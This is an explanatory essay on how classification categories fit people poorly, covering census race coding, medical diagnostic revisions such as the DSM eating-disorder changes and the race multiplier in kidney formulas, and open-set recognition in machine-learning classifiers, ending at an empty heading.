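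Newspapers reported a "multiracial boom". Starr and Pao argue that most of it was an artefact of the new methods. The American Community Survey put the multiracial share at 3.4% in 2019, and the real share can hardly have tripled in a year. The survey then adopted the new form and coding too, and its figure rose to 11.5% in 2020.

The pattern by age is also suspicious. The multiracial count rose fastest among people aged 65 and over, by almost 700%. It should have risen fastest among the young if the cause were more children having parents of different races, or young people becoming more willing to call themselves multiracial.

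Starr and Pao compared the 2019 and 2021 surveys to see which answers had changed, skipping 2020 because of the pandemic. The number of Hispanics recorded as white alone fell by about two thirds, while the number recorded as white and "Some Other Race" grew about eightfold. Among people with ancestry in Kenya, South Africa or Zimbabwe, the number recorded as white fell sharply and the number recorded as Black and white rose sharply, though these groups are small. By 2021, people recorded as white and Native American outnumbered those recorded as Native American alone, and most of the increase came from people who had named no Native ancestry.

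The last comparison is weaker than it looks because the bureau has not released the full written answers from the race question. Starr and Pao instead used a separate ancestry question, for which the survey codes only two answers, so someone who put Cherokee third would seem to have no Native ancestry. Another re-analysis, *Rise of Multiracials*, also found some real growth, particularly among Asian and Black people, alongside a spike among Hispanics in "Some Other Race".

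The National Academies conclude that the exact contribution of each cause is "not knowable", because the bureau has never coded the same people's answers by both the 2010 and the 2020 methods. As a rough estimate, if 3.4% of the 2020 population (about 11.3 million people) was multiracial by the old methods, the remaining roughly 22 million people in the category are probably there because of the new form and coding. A few of them may have ticked a second box because the new form prompted them to.

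The bureau acknowledges that its changes produced much of the increase, but regards the result as a better picture of "how people prefer to self-identify". That is hard to accept in the case of people who ticked one box and had another added by the bureau. Some who wrote "Cherokee" under "White" may have meant it as a second race, but nobody has asked them.

The recoding also affected the count of white people. The bureau announced that the white-alone population had fallen by 8.6% since 2010, and Starr said in an email quoted by Fortune (2025) that this fed "an unwarranted panic among white conservatives about demographic change". The recoding may also have legal effects. If a man ticks only "White" but writes "South African", the bureau can recode him as white and Black, and the rule from 2000 then counts him as Black when officials enforce civil rights law.

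### The 2024 standard

In March 2024 OMB adopted the single question. The Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation* lists seven equal categories: the five races of the 1997 standard, plus "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African". People may choose as many as they like, and federal agencies must also collect more detail on most forms, such as Lebanese or Hmong.

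The evidence for this revision is unusually good because the bureau tested the question on real households in 2015. The share of people in "Some Other Race" was 10.2% with two separate questions and 1.5% with the single one. The share who were white, alone or with another category, fell only from 78.6% to 75.2%. Among people with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds, use of "Some Other Race" fell from 12% to 3% when they had a category of their own. The bureau also interviewed people a second time, and those with such backgrounds chose the new category when it was offered.

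The single question can hide the race of Hispanic respondents. In the test, about 70% of Hispanics chose only "Hispanic", and only 1.3% appeared as Black alone. A Black Dominican may tick both boxes, but many people tick just one, so a study of how employers treat darker-skinned Latinos could lose much of its data. Some people of Middle Eastern descent did not want their own category, and Schuster reports that some of their leaders feared it would mark them as outsiders.

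Other opponents object to classifying people by race at all, so better-fitting categories would not satisfy them. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current OMB director, Russell Vought, called the standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

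Agencies have made little progress in adopting the standard since President Trump returned to office. In September 2025, OMB gave them six more months to comply. That December, its chief statistician announced a review of the standard and how it was developed, according to Michigan Public's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025). In March 2026, OMB postponed the agencies' adoption plans by another year. In April, the Census Bureau told Talking Points Memo that it would go ahead with its plan to switch the American Community Survey to the new standard in 2027. But in a notice dated 11 May, it said the survey would use the 1997 standard instead.

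### The proposal to stop asking

In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed leaving race and ethnicity off the 2030 census. Its notice, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), argues that the Constitution requires a head count to divide seats in Congress, and that this count should be "colorblind". *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the administration also expects the change to protect privacy and improve response rates. The American Community Survey could still ask about race.

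The constitutional argument is at least consistent, though Americans have used census race data for many other purposes. The practical reasons are weaker. Earlier in the summer the administration had banned the privacy protections the bureau adopted for 2020. A shorter form may well encourage people to reply, but the same notice raises the possibility of asking about legal status. The bureau's research suggests that asking about citizenship makes the count less accurate, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

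Critics reply that the survey can't replace the census. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), the census consultant Terri Ann Lowenthal says the survey's race data are not detailed enough to enforce laws on voting, housing and schooling. The survey also covers only a sample, and statisticians use the full count to check and adjust samples. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* adds that death rates by race can't be calculated without knowing how many people are in each group. Black Americans, for example, die of heart disease at a rate 21% higher than that of white Americans. It also says that some federal grants to tribes depend on the census count of American Indians and Alaska Natives.

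The consultation had received nearly 150,000 comments when it closed on 2 November, and six former census directors were among the writers, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). An analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed the proposal, but people with strong objections are the most likely to write. The proposal would also exclude most immigrants without a green card from the count used to allocate seats, so some of the opposition is unrelated to race.

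The Census Bureau says it could take demographic data from existing government records. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts this way, or whether the records would replace people's own answers in 2030. It is also unclear how good the records are. Advancing Justice-AAJC (2024), an Asian American civil rights group, knew of no exhaustive analysis of the race data in federal and state records.

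The bureau's existing methods for handling missing answers suggest some of the risks. In 2020 it had to fill in race for 9.2% of people who had answered at least one other question. Where it could, it used other answers on the form, an earlier census or survey, or another member of the household. Otherwise it used the race of a neighbour. For some statistics it also has to match the census to birth and death records, many of which have never had a "Some Other Race" category. To do so, it has given people in that category the race of someone in their household or nearby who gave the same answer about being Hispanic.

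These methods can produce tolerable totals, but they restore the old practice of assigning people a race. Records also keep the categories of the original forms. An Iranian American whom an agency recorded as white in 2015 would still be counted as white in 2030 and would have no chance to correct it.

The bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027, and no final rule seems to have appeared yet. A new president could reverse the plan after taking office in January 2029, about a year before the count.

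### A new question about a small group

The 2021 census of England and Wales shows that a well-meant new question can go wrong even when people answer for themselves. It was the first to ask everyone aged 16 and over, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People who ticked "No" could write in their gender identity. The question was voluntary, and 94% answered it. About 262,000 people, or 0.5% of those aged 16 and over, answered "No".

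The highest local shares were, unexpectedly, in Newham and Brent, two London boroughs where many residents grew up speaking another language, rather than in places such as Brighton with large LGBT communities. The sociologist Michael Biggs argued that people with weaker English had misread the question and ticked "No" by mistake. About 118,000 of the 262,000 people who ticked "No" had written no identity, so it was impossible to tell from their answers whether they had misread the question.

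A question can work for 99.8% of the population and still badly inflate the count of a small group. About 45.4 million people answered yes. If another one in 500 people whose gender matched their registered sex had misread the question, about 91,000 more people would have been wrongly counted as trans, equal to more than a third of the 262,000 total. The same rate of mistakes among 262,000 trans people would remove only about 500 from the count.

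Scotland's 2022 census asked more plainly whether people considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and 0.44% said yes. The similar total suggests that the English and Welsh figure may not be badly wrong nationally, though the two questions cover slightly different groups. The local figures are more doubtful. The Office for National Statistics, which ran the English and Welsh census, accepted that some patterns in the data were consistent with people misunderstanding the question, but could not prove that they had. In September 2024, the English and Welsh figures lost their status as accredited official statistics at the office's request.

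### How to tell whether a revision improved the fit

A smaller residual category is the most common evidence that a revision worked. It is good evidence when people choose another category instead, as they did in the 2015 test, but no evidence when officials assign them a neighbour's race. A higher count for a new or small group is poor evidence on its own, since recoding or misreading can also raise the count.

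A more convincing test would randomly assign people to fill in the old or the new form, then interview some from each group about how they see themselves. The interviewers should not know which form each person filled in, and should let people answer in their own words. If 80% of people given the old form and 90% of those given the new one were in a category they accept, the revision would have improved the fit. The researchers would have to report results separately for small groups, because an improvement for millions of Latinos could easily hide new errors among white Kenyans or Black Dominicans.

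The interviews should include people who skipped the question. Some will have skipped it because no category fit, and a further revision might help them. Others will say they don't want the government to record their race or gender at all, and adding categories would not reduce their number.

For 2020, the Census Bureau could do part of this work without interviewing anyone. It holds the original answers and could run a sample of them through both the 2010 and the 2020 coding rules. That would show how many people ticked a single box and were counted as multiracial only because of what they wrote under it.

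## Do revised categories fit better? The record of medical classification

Medicine needs a code even for a patient whose condition nobody understands. A hospital that leaves a diagnosis blank may not get paid for the treatment, and a country that didn't classify deaths by cause couldn't tell whether cancer was becoming more common. By contrast, the government still counts people who leave a census question about race blank.

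Many of these codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), published by the World Health Organization (WHO). The current edition, ICD-11, has about 15,000 categories. Its reference guide, WHO's *ICD-11 MMS*, requires the categories to be mutually exclusive and to cover every disease, which makes the closed-set assumption a rule. WHO follows this rule by including residual categories throughout the classification.

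### Two kinds of leftover

The ICD separates two situations that a single "other" box would combine. A coder chooses "unspecified" when the patient's record lacks the detail needed to pick a category. For example, if a doctor writes only "duodenal ulcer", the code is "duodenal ulcer, unspecified". A coder chooses "other" when the record is detailed but the ICD has no category for what it describes.

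The distinction between "other" and "unspecified" helps whoever revises the list. Many cases under "other" suggest a missing label, while many under "unspecified" suggest poor records, which new labels would not improve.

A code can still look more certain than the record behind it. Coders treat "pharyngitis" with no further detail as acute pharyngitis, because that is what doctors usually mean. Before the eighth revision of the ICD, they assumed that an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause was due to syphilis. A historian who relied on those statistics without knowing this would overestimate the damage syphilis did.

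WHO also forbids software from prompting doctors with a list of diagnoses, because a list limits what they record. Doctors describe the condition first, and someone then looks for a match among more than 120,000 indexed terms. Even when a condition is coded under a residual category such as "other", ICD-11 can keep an identifier for the exact condition, so researchers can later count the cases and argue for a new category. When deciding whether to add one, WHO considers how common the condition is, the medical evidence, continuity with earlier editions and the need to keep the list short. A rare disease may therefore stay under "other" even if doctors understand it well.

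### When the leftovers were the largest group

The American Psychiatric Association publishes a separate manual for psychiatrists, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Its fourth edition, DSM-IV, named two main eating disorders: anorexia nervosa, in which people starve themselves to a dangerously low weight, and bulimia nervosa, in which they binge and then try to prevent weight gain, for instance by vomiting. Anyone else with a serious eating disorder received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified".

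Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, pointed out that EDNOS was the most common eating disorder diagnosis in routine practice, yet nobody had studied how to treat it. Researchers tend to neglect residual diagnoses, so doctors had the least evidence on how to treat their most typical patients. *An update on the prevalence of eating disorders in the general population* cites findings that the residual disorders did at least as much physical and psychological damage as anorexia or bulimia.

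The fifth edition, DSM-5, was meant to shrink the residual category in 2013. It gave binge eating disorder, previously part of that category, its own entry. It also loosened the criteria for anorexia and bulimia, so that a woman could be diagnosed with anorexia even if she still menstruated. It renamed the remainder "other specified" and "unspecified", but Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015) note in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5* that the criteria for belonging to it stayed the same.

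Several research teams have applied both editions to the same people, a test the Census Bureau has not run on its 2020 answers. *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era*, a review of such work, reports that the residual category shrank and the named disorders grew to match. In one study of 2,825 women, the share classified as ever having had anorexia rose from 2.2% under the old edition to 3.6% under the new one, although the women's health had not changed.

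How much the residual category shrinks can depend on how researchers count. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* applied both editions to about 100 people with obesity.

| Diagnosis | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia nervosa | 2 | 2 |
| Binge eating disorder | 9 | 9 |
| Residual category | 18 | 21 |
| Any eating disorder | 29 | 32 |

The researchers listed binge eating disorder separately under both editions, and on that count the residual share of diagnoses rose slightly, from 62% to 66%. But DSM-IV officially put binge eating disorder in the residual category, and counting it there raises the DSM-IV share to 27 of the 29 diagnoses, or 93%. Measured this way, the revision cut the residual share by more than a quarter, and all the improvement came from naming one group that psychiatrists already recognised. The sample is small and unlike most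 clinics' patients, so the percentages don't generalise.

Having a named diagnosis makes it easier to recruit patients for a trial, which helps people with binge eating disorder. But the revision also means that figures for anorexia from before and after 2013 are no longer comparable. People still in the residual category have gained little, and nobody can name their condition until someone works out what these patients have in common.

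### Removing homosexuality from the manual

The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, called homosexuality a "sociopathic personality disturbance," and the second, in 1968, changed this to "sexual deviation." Gay people who campaigned against the DSM wanted no diagnosis at all, rather than a better one, because they did not regard themselves as ill.

They began protesting at the association's annual meetings in 1970. *The weight of harm* describes how they disrupted a talk by Nathaniel McConaghy about aversive conditioning, a treatment that tries to suppress a desire by pairing it with something unpleasant. According to *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, which compares the two reclassifications, no single discovery made psychiatrists reconsider. The protests started a debate that ran for three years in journals, committees and conferences.

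The evidence in that debate included Alfred Kinsey's surveys, which had found homosexual activity among 37% of men. This suggested a normal variation in behaviour but did not prove it, since diseases such as tooth decay can also be common. The association's Nomenclature Committee had to decide what makes something a mental disorder. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, the committee concluded that disorders regularly cause distress or broadly impair social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does not meet this test.

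On 15 December 1973, the association's board voted to remove the diagnosis. Psychoanalysts objected, and the question went to the members. About 10,000 voted, and 58% of them upheld the decision.

A vote can be a reasonable way for a profession to settle a definition. When astronomers voted on Pluto, they were deciding what "planet" should mean, and they agreed about Pluto's size and orbit. The psychiatrists had a similar choice to make about "disorder". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, describes them comparing theories that treated homosexuality as an illness with theories that treated it as normal. The protesters made psychiatrists defend a definition that many had taken for granted.

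The removal was incomplete, because the third edition, in 1980, included "egodystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis for people distressed by their own orientation. *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach* dates this diagnosis's removal to 1987. A man who was miserable because his family had rejected him could meet the distress test, and his misery would then be classified as a disorder in him.

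### Keeping gender incongruence but moving it

Many trans people also objected to a psychiatric label, but some would have lost their treatment if it had been deleted. Being gay requires no medical care, but a trans woman who wants hormones needs a doctor, and the clinic or insurer usually requires a diagnostic code.

ICD-10, the previous edition, listed "transsexualism" among the mental and behavioural disorders. The working group that reviewed it for WHO wanted to "abandon the psychopathological model of transgender people", as quoted in *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood*. ICD-11 replaces the old diagnosis with "gender incongruence", a marked and persistent mismatch between the gender someone experiences and the sex assigned to them. *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* explains that WHO kept a diagnosis to preserve access to health services but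 moved it to a new chapter on sexual health.

The wording of the diagnosis also changed. ICD-10 referred to the "opposite sex" and was written for patients who wanted a complete transition. That description was a poor fit for non-binary people who wanted some treatment but did not want to become a man or a woman. At best, they could have received the residual code, "other gender identity disorders". ICD-11 is not limited in this way, so the revision also gave them a label they had lacked.

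WHO's working group chose not to require distress for a diagnosis. It observed that some people who ask for treatment, particularly adolescents in accepting surroundings, are neither distressed nor impaired. Requiring distress would exclude them from treatment because their families support them. The American manual, by contrast, adopted a diagnosis of "gender dysphoria" in 2013 that emphasises distress.

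Childhood was the hardest case. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* describes the conflict between ensuring care and avoiding stigma, which the working group tried to resolve by keeping a separate diagnosis with stricter criteria. The argument that people need a diagnosis to get care is weaker for young children, because they don't receive hormones or surgery. They may need counselling, but it isn't obvious that they need a diagnosis of incongruence to get it.

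It is also hard to tell how much the move has reduced stigma, since a relative or employer who learns of the diagnosis is unlikely to ask which chapter it comes from. A clearer, practical advantage is that a clinic can treat a trans patient without recording a mental disorder.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying planets because people can find out how they are classified. He called the result the looping effect. As Tsou (2025) describes it, the meaning of a classification changes the people it covers, and these changes then force a revision of the classification.

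Homosexuality is one of Hacking's examples. A man who learned in 1968 that he had a "sexual deviation" might hide it, look for a cure, or seek out other men with the same label and protest. If enough men protest, psychiatrists start meeting gay people who are neither ashamed nor asking for help, and who no longer fit the manual's description. After the manual is revised, other men grow up without the diagnosis and see themselves differently again.

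If Hacking is right, a category that fits badly today may have fitted well enough when it was written, and no revision will be final. The theory is hard to test because a researcher has to separate a label's effect on people from everything else that was changing, which in the early 1970s included a growing gay rights movement. The effect is also likely to be weaker for conditions with a stable biological cause. The symptoms of schizophrenia, for example, may stay much the same whatever patients know about their diagnosis.

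The category a clinic records for a patient can determine when that patient gets a kidney transplant, even though it has no effect on how fast the patient's kidneys filter blood.

### The race multiplier in kidney tests

Doctors judge kidneys by how much blood they filter, in millilitres a minute adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult scores above 90. Measuring the rate directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The standard formula from 2009, for a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, was

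141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.46, this gives about 18 if the laboratory records him as not Black and about 20.9 (18 × 1.159) if it records him as Black.

The difference mattered because patients in the American transplant system began to build up waiting time only at a score of 20 or less, or when they started dialysis, even though a hospital could register them at any time (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*). Patients with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. When a laboratory multiplied a Black man's score by 1.159, any score between about 17.3 and 20 rose above the threshold, so he could be on the list without building up waiting time.

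The formula for estimating kidney function had two racial categories, Black and everyone else. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces this to a 1999 study in which staff assigned each patient's race themselves, apparently by skin colour. The researchers then counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 "other" patients as white. They found that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than other patients with the same level of kidney function. They suggested that this was because Black people had more muscle, citing studies that Mohottige and colleagues consider badly flawed. The 2009 formula drew on several studies that defined race in different ways.

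A patient with one Black parent had no defined score. The kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya, quoted in AJMC's *Flawed Racial Assumptions in eGFR Have Care Implications in CKD*, said there was no guidance for people of mixed race. ADLM, a laboratory medicine organisation, gives the example of Barack Obama. With the creatinine level above, a man like him could score 18 or 20.9 depending on whether his doctor classified him as Black, and only the score of 18 would start his wait.

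A later version with four racial categories did not solve the problem. Both it and the original missed the true rate by 30 or more in groups of Japanese and South African patients. The multiplier for Black patients also worked poorly in several African countries, which is strong evidence against the idea that it captured something Black people share.

### The 2021 formula

Inker (2021) and a large team fitted a new formula to the old data without using race. For the same man it is

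142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

which gives about 19.4, whatever his race. The team then compared several formulas with directly measured filtration rates in 4,050 other people. The table shows the typical error for each group.

| Formula | Black patients | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
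| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

On average, the new formula errs by about as much for Black patients as the old one did, but in the opposite direction. It is less accurate for everyone else, and the gap between the groups has grown from 3.2 to 7.5. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the multiplier along these lines, arguing that patients should get the same treatment at the same level of kidney function, not at the same level of creatinine. That principle is sound. Underestimating kidney function can also harm patients, because doctors may give them too little of a cancer drug or leave them out of a trial.

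Averages over all patients don't show how the old formula performed near the transplant threshold. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and found that the old formula overestimated their filtration rate when their kidney function was low. Without the multiplier, their estimates would have fallen below the threshold of 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner. The old formula's errors did the most harm to the sickest Black patients, which is a good reason to drop it even if its average error was no larger than the new formula's.

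A better solution is to also measure cystatin C, another protein that the kidneys filter from the blood, whose level depends much less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does. In tests by Inker's team, a formula that used both measurements and left out race was more accurate than the new creatinine formula and had a smaller gap between the groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* notes that another team, which found that dropping race made creatinine formulas worse, also saw promise in cystatin C. The second blood test largely removes the need to use race as a rough proxy for whatever raised creatinine in some patients.

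### Giving back the lost time

In July 2022 the American transplant network barred hospitals from using formulas that include race. This helped new patients but did not correct the waiting time of Black patients already on the list whom the old formula had delayed. From January 2023, the network gave hospitals a year to find these patients and backdate their waiting time. It had planned to make this optional, but made it mandatory after most of the public comments called for a requirement.

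The rule covered only patients whose scores the multiplier had raised above the threshold. A patient who scored 22 by the old formula and 19 without race qualified, but one whose score fell from 14 to 11 did not, because both scores were low enough to start the wait.

Hospitals could often prove a case with a single old laboratory report, because large laboratories had printed two results for every patient, one for Black people and one for everyone else. Where a report gave only one result, staff could recalculate the score. The correction was open only to Black candidates, so the network still had to use the racial category it had banned from the formula. The correction could easily have missed a mixed-race patient whom one clinic had scored as Black and another had registered under a different race.

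HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 patients had received a correction by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Because the study compared rates before and after the policy, another change at the same time could explain part of the rise, but only if it affected Black candidates almost exclusively.

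The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the patients who got a correction had received a kidney by the end of the study. Fewer than a third of Black candidates got a correction. Some had learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Others may have been registered at hospitals without the staff to search through years of records from elsewhere.

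### When revision works

The kidney formula is the easiest of these revisions to judge, because researchers could measure filtration directly and check each version against the measurements. Psychiatrists have no comparable measurement for an eating disorder or a gender identity, so they have to rely on weaker signs, such as a smaller residual category or fewer objections from patients. The DSM-5 figures show how easily a smaller residual category can mislead.

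The successful revisions also addressed the particular reason the old category didn't fit. Binge eating disorder needed its own name. Homosexuality needed to be removed from the manual, but removing the diagnosis used for trans patients would have left them without a code for their treatment. Adding a third racial multiplier for people with one Black parent would have given Obama a kidney function score, but it would not have made race a better guide to how well his kidneys worked.

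None of the revisions helped people automatically. A patient who lost two years under the old formula got them back only if a hospital still had the test result and someone looked for it.

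## Can software tell when none of its categories apply?

A hospital coder who files a well-documented disease under "other" has read the record and found that no category matches the disease. A classifier that declines to answer when its top percentage is low detects only that its labels have similar scores. This can happen when one of the labels fits, and may not happen when none does. Researchers in open-set recognition try to build programs that classify known categories and detect inputs that belong to none of them. If this worked on people, a program could detect that none of its labels fit someone, even if its designers had never thought of that person's category.

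### Labels that extend forever

Suppose a program tells apples from melons by weight, with a boundary at 700 grams. It would label a 50-kilogram sack of cement a melon, with more confidence than it would have for any real melon, because the sack is further from the boundary. Neural networks can fail in the same way, giving softmax percentages close to 100% for inputs unlike anything in their training data.

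In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, objected that almost all tests of image recognition used only categories that the program already knew. They redefined the task so that the program has to keep the sum of two quantities low:

open space risk + λ × error rate on known categories

The designer chooses λ to set how much ordinary errors count. Open space risk is the share of the labelled region that lies far from all the training data. If the training melons weigh between 1 and 3 kilograms and the program labels anything from 1 to 5 kilograms a melon, half of its melon range is open space. If the range has no upper limit, nearly all of it is open space.

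An upper limit of 3 kilograms would exclude the cement, but the program would still classify a 2-kilogram cabbage as a melon. It can't detect the cabbage by weight, whatever the limits, because cabbages and melons can weigh the same.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

OpenMax, a method from 2016, adds an "unknown" label to a network that somebody has already trained. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, describe how it works:

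1. For each category, average the network's internal measurements of the training pictures.
2. Measure how far each training picture lies from its category's average, and fit a curve to the largest distances. The curve shows how far out a genuine member of the category can be.
3. For a new picture, use the curves to reduce the score of each category that the picture lies unusually far from.
4. Give the points removed to "unknown".
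5. Answer "unknown" if that score is the highest, or if the best remaining score is below a threshold.

Suppose a face scores 8 for "male" and 3 for "female" but lies so far from both averages that OpenMax keeps only a quarter of the first score and half of the second. The scores become 2 and 1.5, and OpenMax gives the 7.5 points it removed to "unknown". Softmax then converts the three scores into probabilities, and "unknown" gets 99%.

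Sun and Dong report that researchers have gradually dropped this kind of score because it is complicated to compute. Simpler distance scores measure how far a picture is from the nearest category average or from the nearest training pictures. Many researchers still use only a threshold on the highest softmax percentage, known as the confidence score.

Confidence can't separate the two faces from the start of the report, since scores of 2 and 1 give the same percentages as scores of −5 and −6. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that can. For two labels with scores a and b, the energy is

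E = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The sum in brackets is the one that softmax divides by, so the calculation takes almost no extra work.

| Scores for "male" and "female" | Softmax | Sum of the powers | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73%, 27% | 10.11 | −2.3 |
| −5 and −6 | 73%, 27% | 0.0092 | 4.7 |

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first face and reject the second. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top softmax percentage equals the energy plus the top score, which is −2.3 + 2 = −0.3 for the first face and 4.7 − 5 = −0.3 for the second. Adding the top score cancels the difference in energy, so softmax gives both faces the same top percentage.

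The paper also gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The network's top softmax percentage was 100% for a CIFAR-10 picture and 99% for a picture from another collection that fit none of the ten categories. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

A weakness of the energy score is that it depends on the overall level of a classifier's scores, which ordinary training doesn't constrain. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar pictures anyway. Their results suggest it often does, but the training objective doesn't require it.

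### Measuring detection

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%.

Suppose three known pictures have energies of −11, −9 and −6, and two unknown ones have −7 and −4. There are six ways to pair a known picture with an unknown one. The unknown picture has the higher energy in every pair except −6 (known) and −7 (unknown), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

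Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on six collections of unfamiliar pictures. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures, the confidence score also accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones on average, while energy accepted 33%. By AUROC the improvement was much smaller, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and energy did worse than confidence on two of the six collections. In *Open Horizons* (2025), Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues compared confidence, energy and two distance scores on CIFAR-10 with three networks. Energy performed most consistently across the networks. CLIP, a vision-language model, was best at separating known pictures from unknown ones.

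AUROC doesn't depend on how common the people whom no label fits are, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. A detector might catch 90% of these people and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. If there are 500 of them in a group of 1,000, it flags 450 of them and 50 others, so 90% of its flags are right. If there are only 20 in a group of the same size, it flags 18 of them and 98 others, so only 16% of its flags are right.

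### Why a longer list doesn't solve it

Vision-language models need such a detector too. They have learned from pictures of nearly everything, but they still choose from whatever list of labels the user supplies, and Miller and colleagues found that they were poor at detecting when the right label was missing from it. Across the six models and the scores they tried, AUROC ranged from 72% to 85%. Even for the best model, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers let through more than half of the 50,000 wrong ones. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct rejected at least about 89% of the correct answers.

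The raw match between picture and label, measured without softmax, was a worse guide than the softmax percentage. For CLIP, its AUROC was 72%, compared with 80% for softmax. The energy results would suggest roughly the opposite, so a score that works for an ordinary classifier may not work for a vision-language model.

A user could try to avoid the problem by listing every possible label. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding nouns that were related to the existing categories, but not too closely. The models became less accurate on pictures whose label was on the list and worse at detecting pictures whose label was not. Each added label is another that could be wrongly chosen as the best match for a picture.

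They also added nonsense words such as "braxl" to serve as a residual category. If a picture matched one of these words best, it counted as unknown. With 2,500 of these words, one model's errors on pictures with no right label fell from 50,000 to 22,872, counting both confident and unconfident errors. But its accuracy on pictures that did have a right label fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because it also assigned nonsense words to about 4,000 pictures that it had previously labelled correctly.

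A programmer who gives such a model fifty gender terms can expect similar trouble. The longer list includes labels that fit more people, but nothing ensures that the model assigns the right label to each face, and someone may still fit none of the fifty.

### Unknowns that resemble something known

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how vision-language models changed the definition of an unknown input. The term used to mean an input unlike the training data. For these models, it means an input that matches none of the labels the user supplied, even if it resembles the training data. The newer definition is the relevant one for classifying people, since training data from the web probably includes many pictures of non-binary people, but the labels "male" and "female" still leave them out.

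The tests have become harder too. Researchers used to take known and unknown pictures from separate collections, which often differ in obvious ways. Many now split the categories of a single collection into known and unknown, so an unknown picture can closely resemble a known one.

Some unknown categories are so close to a known one that the model treats them as part of it. *Beyond Retraining* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on pictures of household and office objects, with some categories missing from the list of labels. For more than half of the missing categories, CLIP tended to choose one particular listed category. It labelled nearly all the keyboards "computer", and often mistook spoons for forks and trash cans for buckets. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in open-set recognition generally, where unknown inputs that resemble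 a known category get unjustifiably high confidence.

Zhao and colleagues make small random changes to a network and check whether its answers change, which can reveal that a confident answer is fragile. Li and colleagues find what the pictures that most clearly fit none of the categories have in common, partly remove that from every picture, and score the pictures again. They warn that forcing the model to separate keyboards from computers would damage it, because the two are related.

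Both teams report better detection on standard collections of pictures, but a small group of people would be harder to detect. Li and colleagues set their threshold by fitting two bell curves to the scores, one for known pictures and one for unknown, and choosing a point between the peaks. Twenty people in a thousand might not produce a visible second peak. Li and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied considerably between sets of pictures, so a company couldn't safely reuse a threshold from a test on objects.

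Photographs of non-binary people are likely to resemble the known categories even more than keyboards resemble computers, because they show the same kinds of faces, hair and clothes as photographs of men and women. A score based on distance from the training data might instead flag people the labels fit but the training pictures left out, such as dark-skinned women if nearly all the women pictured had light skin. Sun and Dong distinguish a new category from a new appearance of an old one, but a high distance score doesn't show which of the two caused it.

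### A model that could answer "nonbinary"

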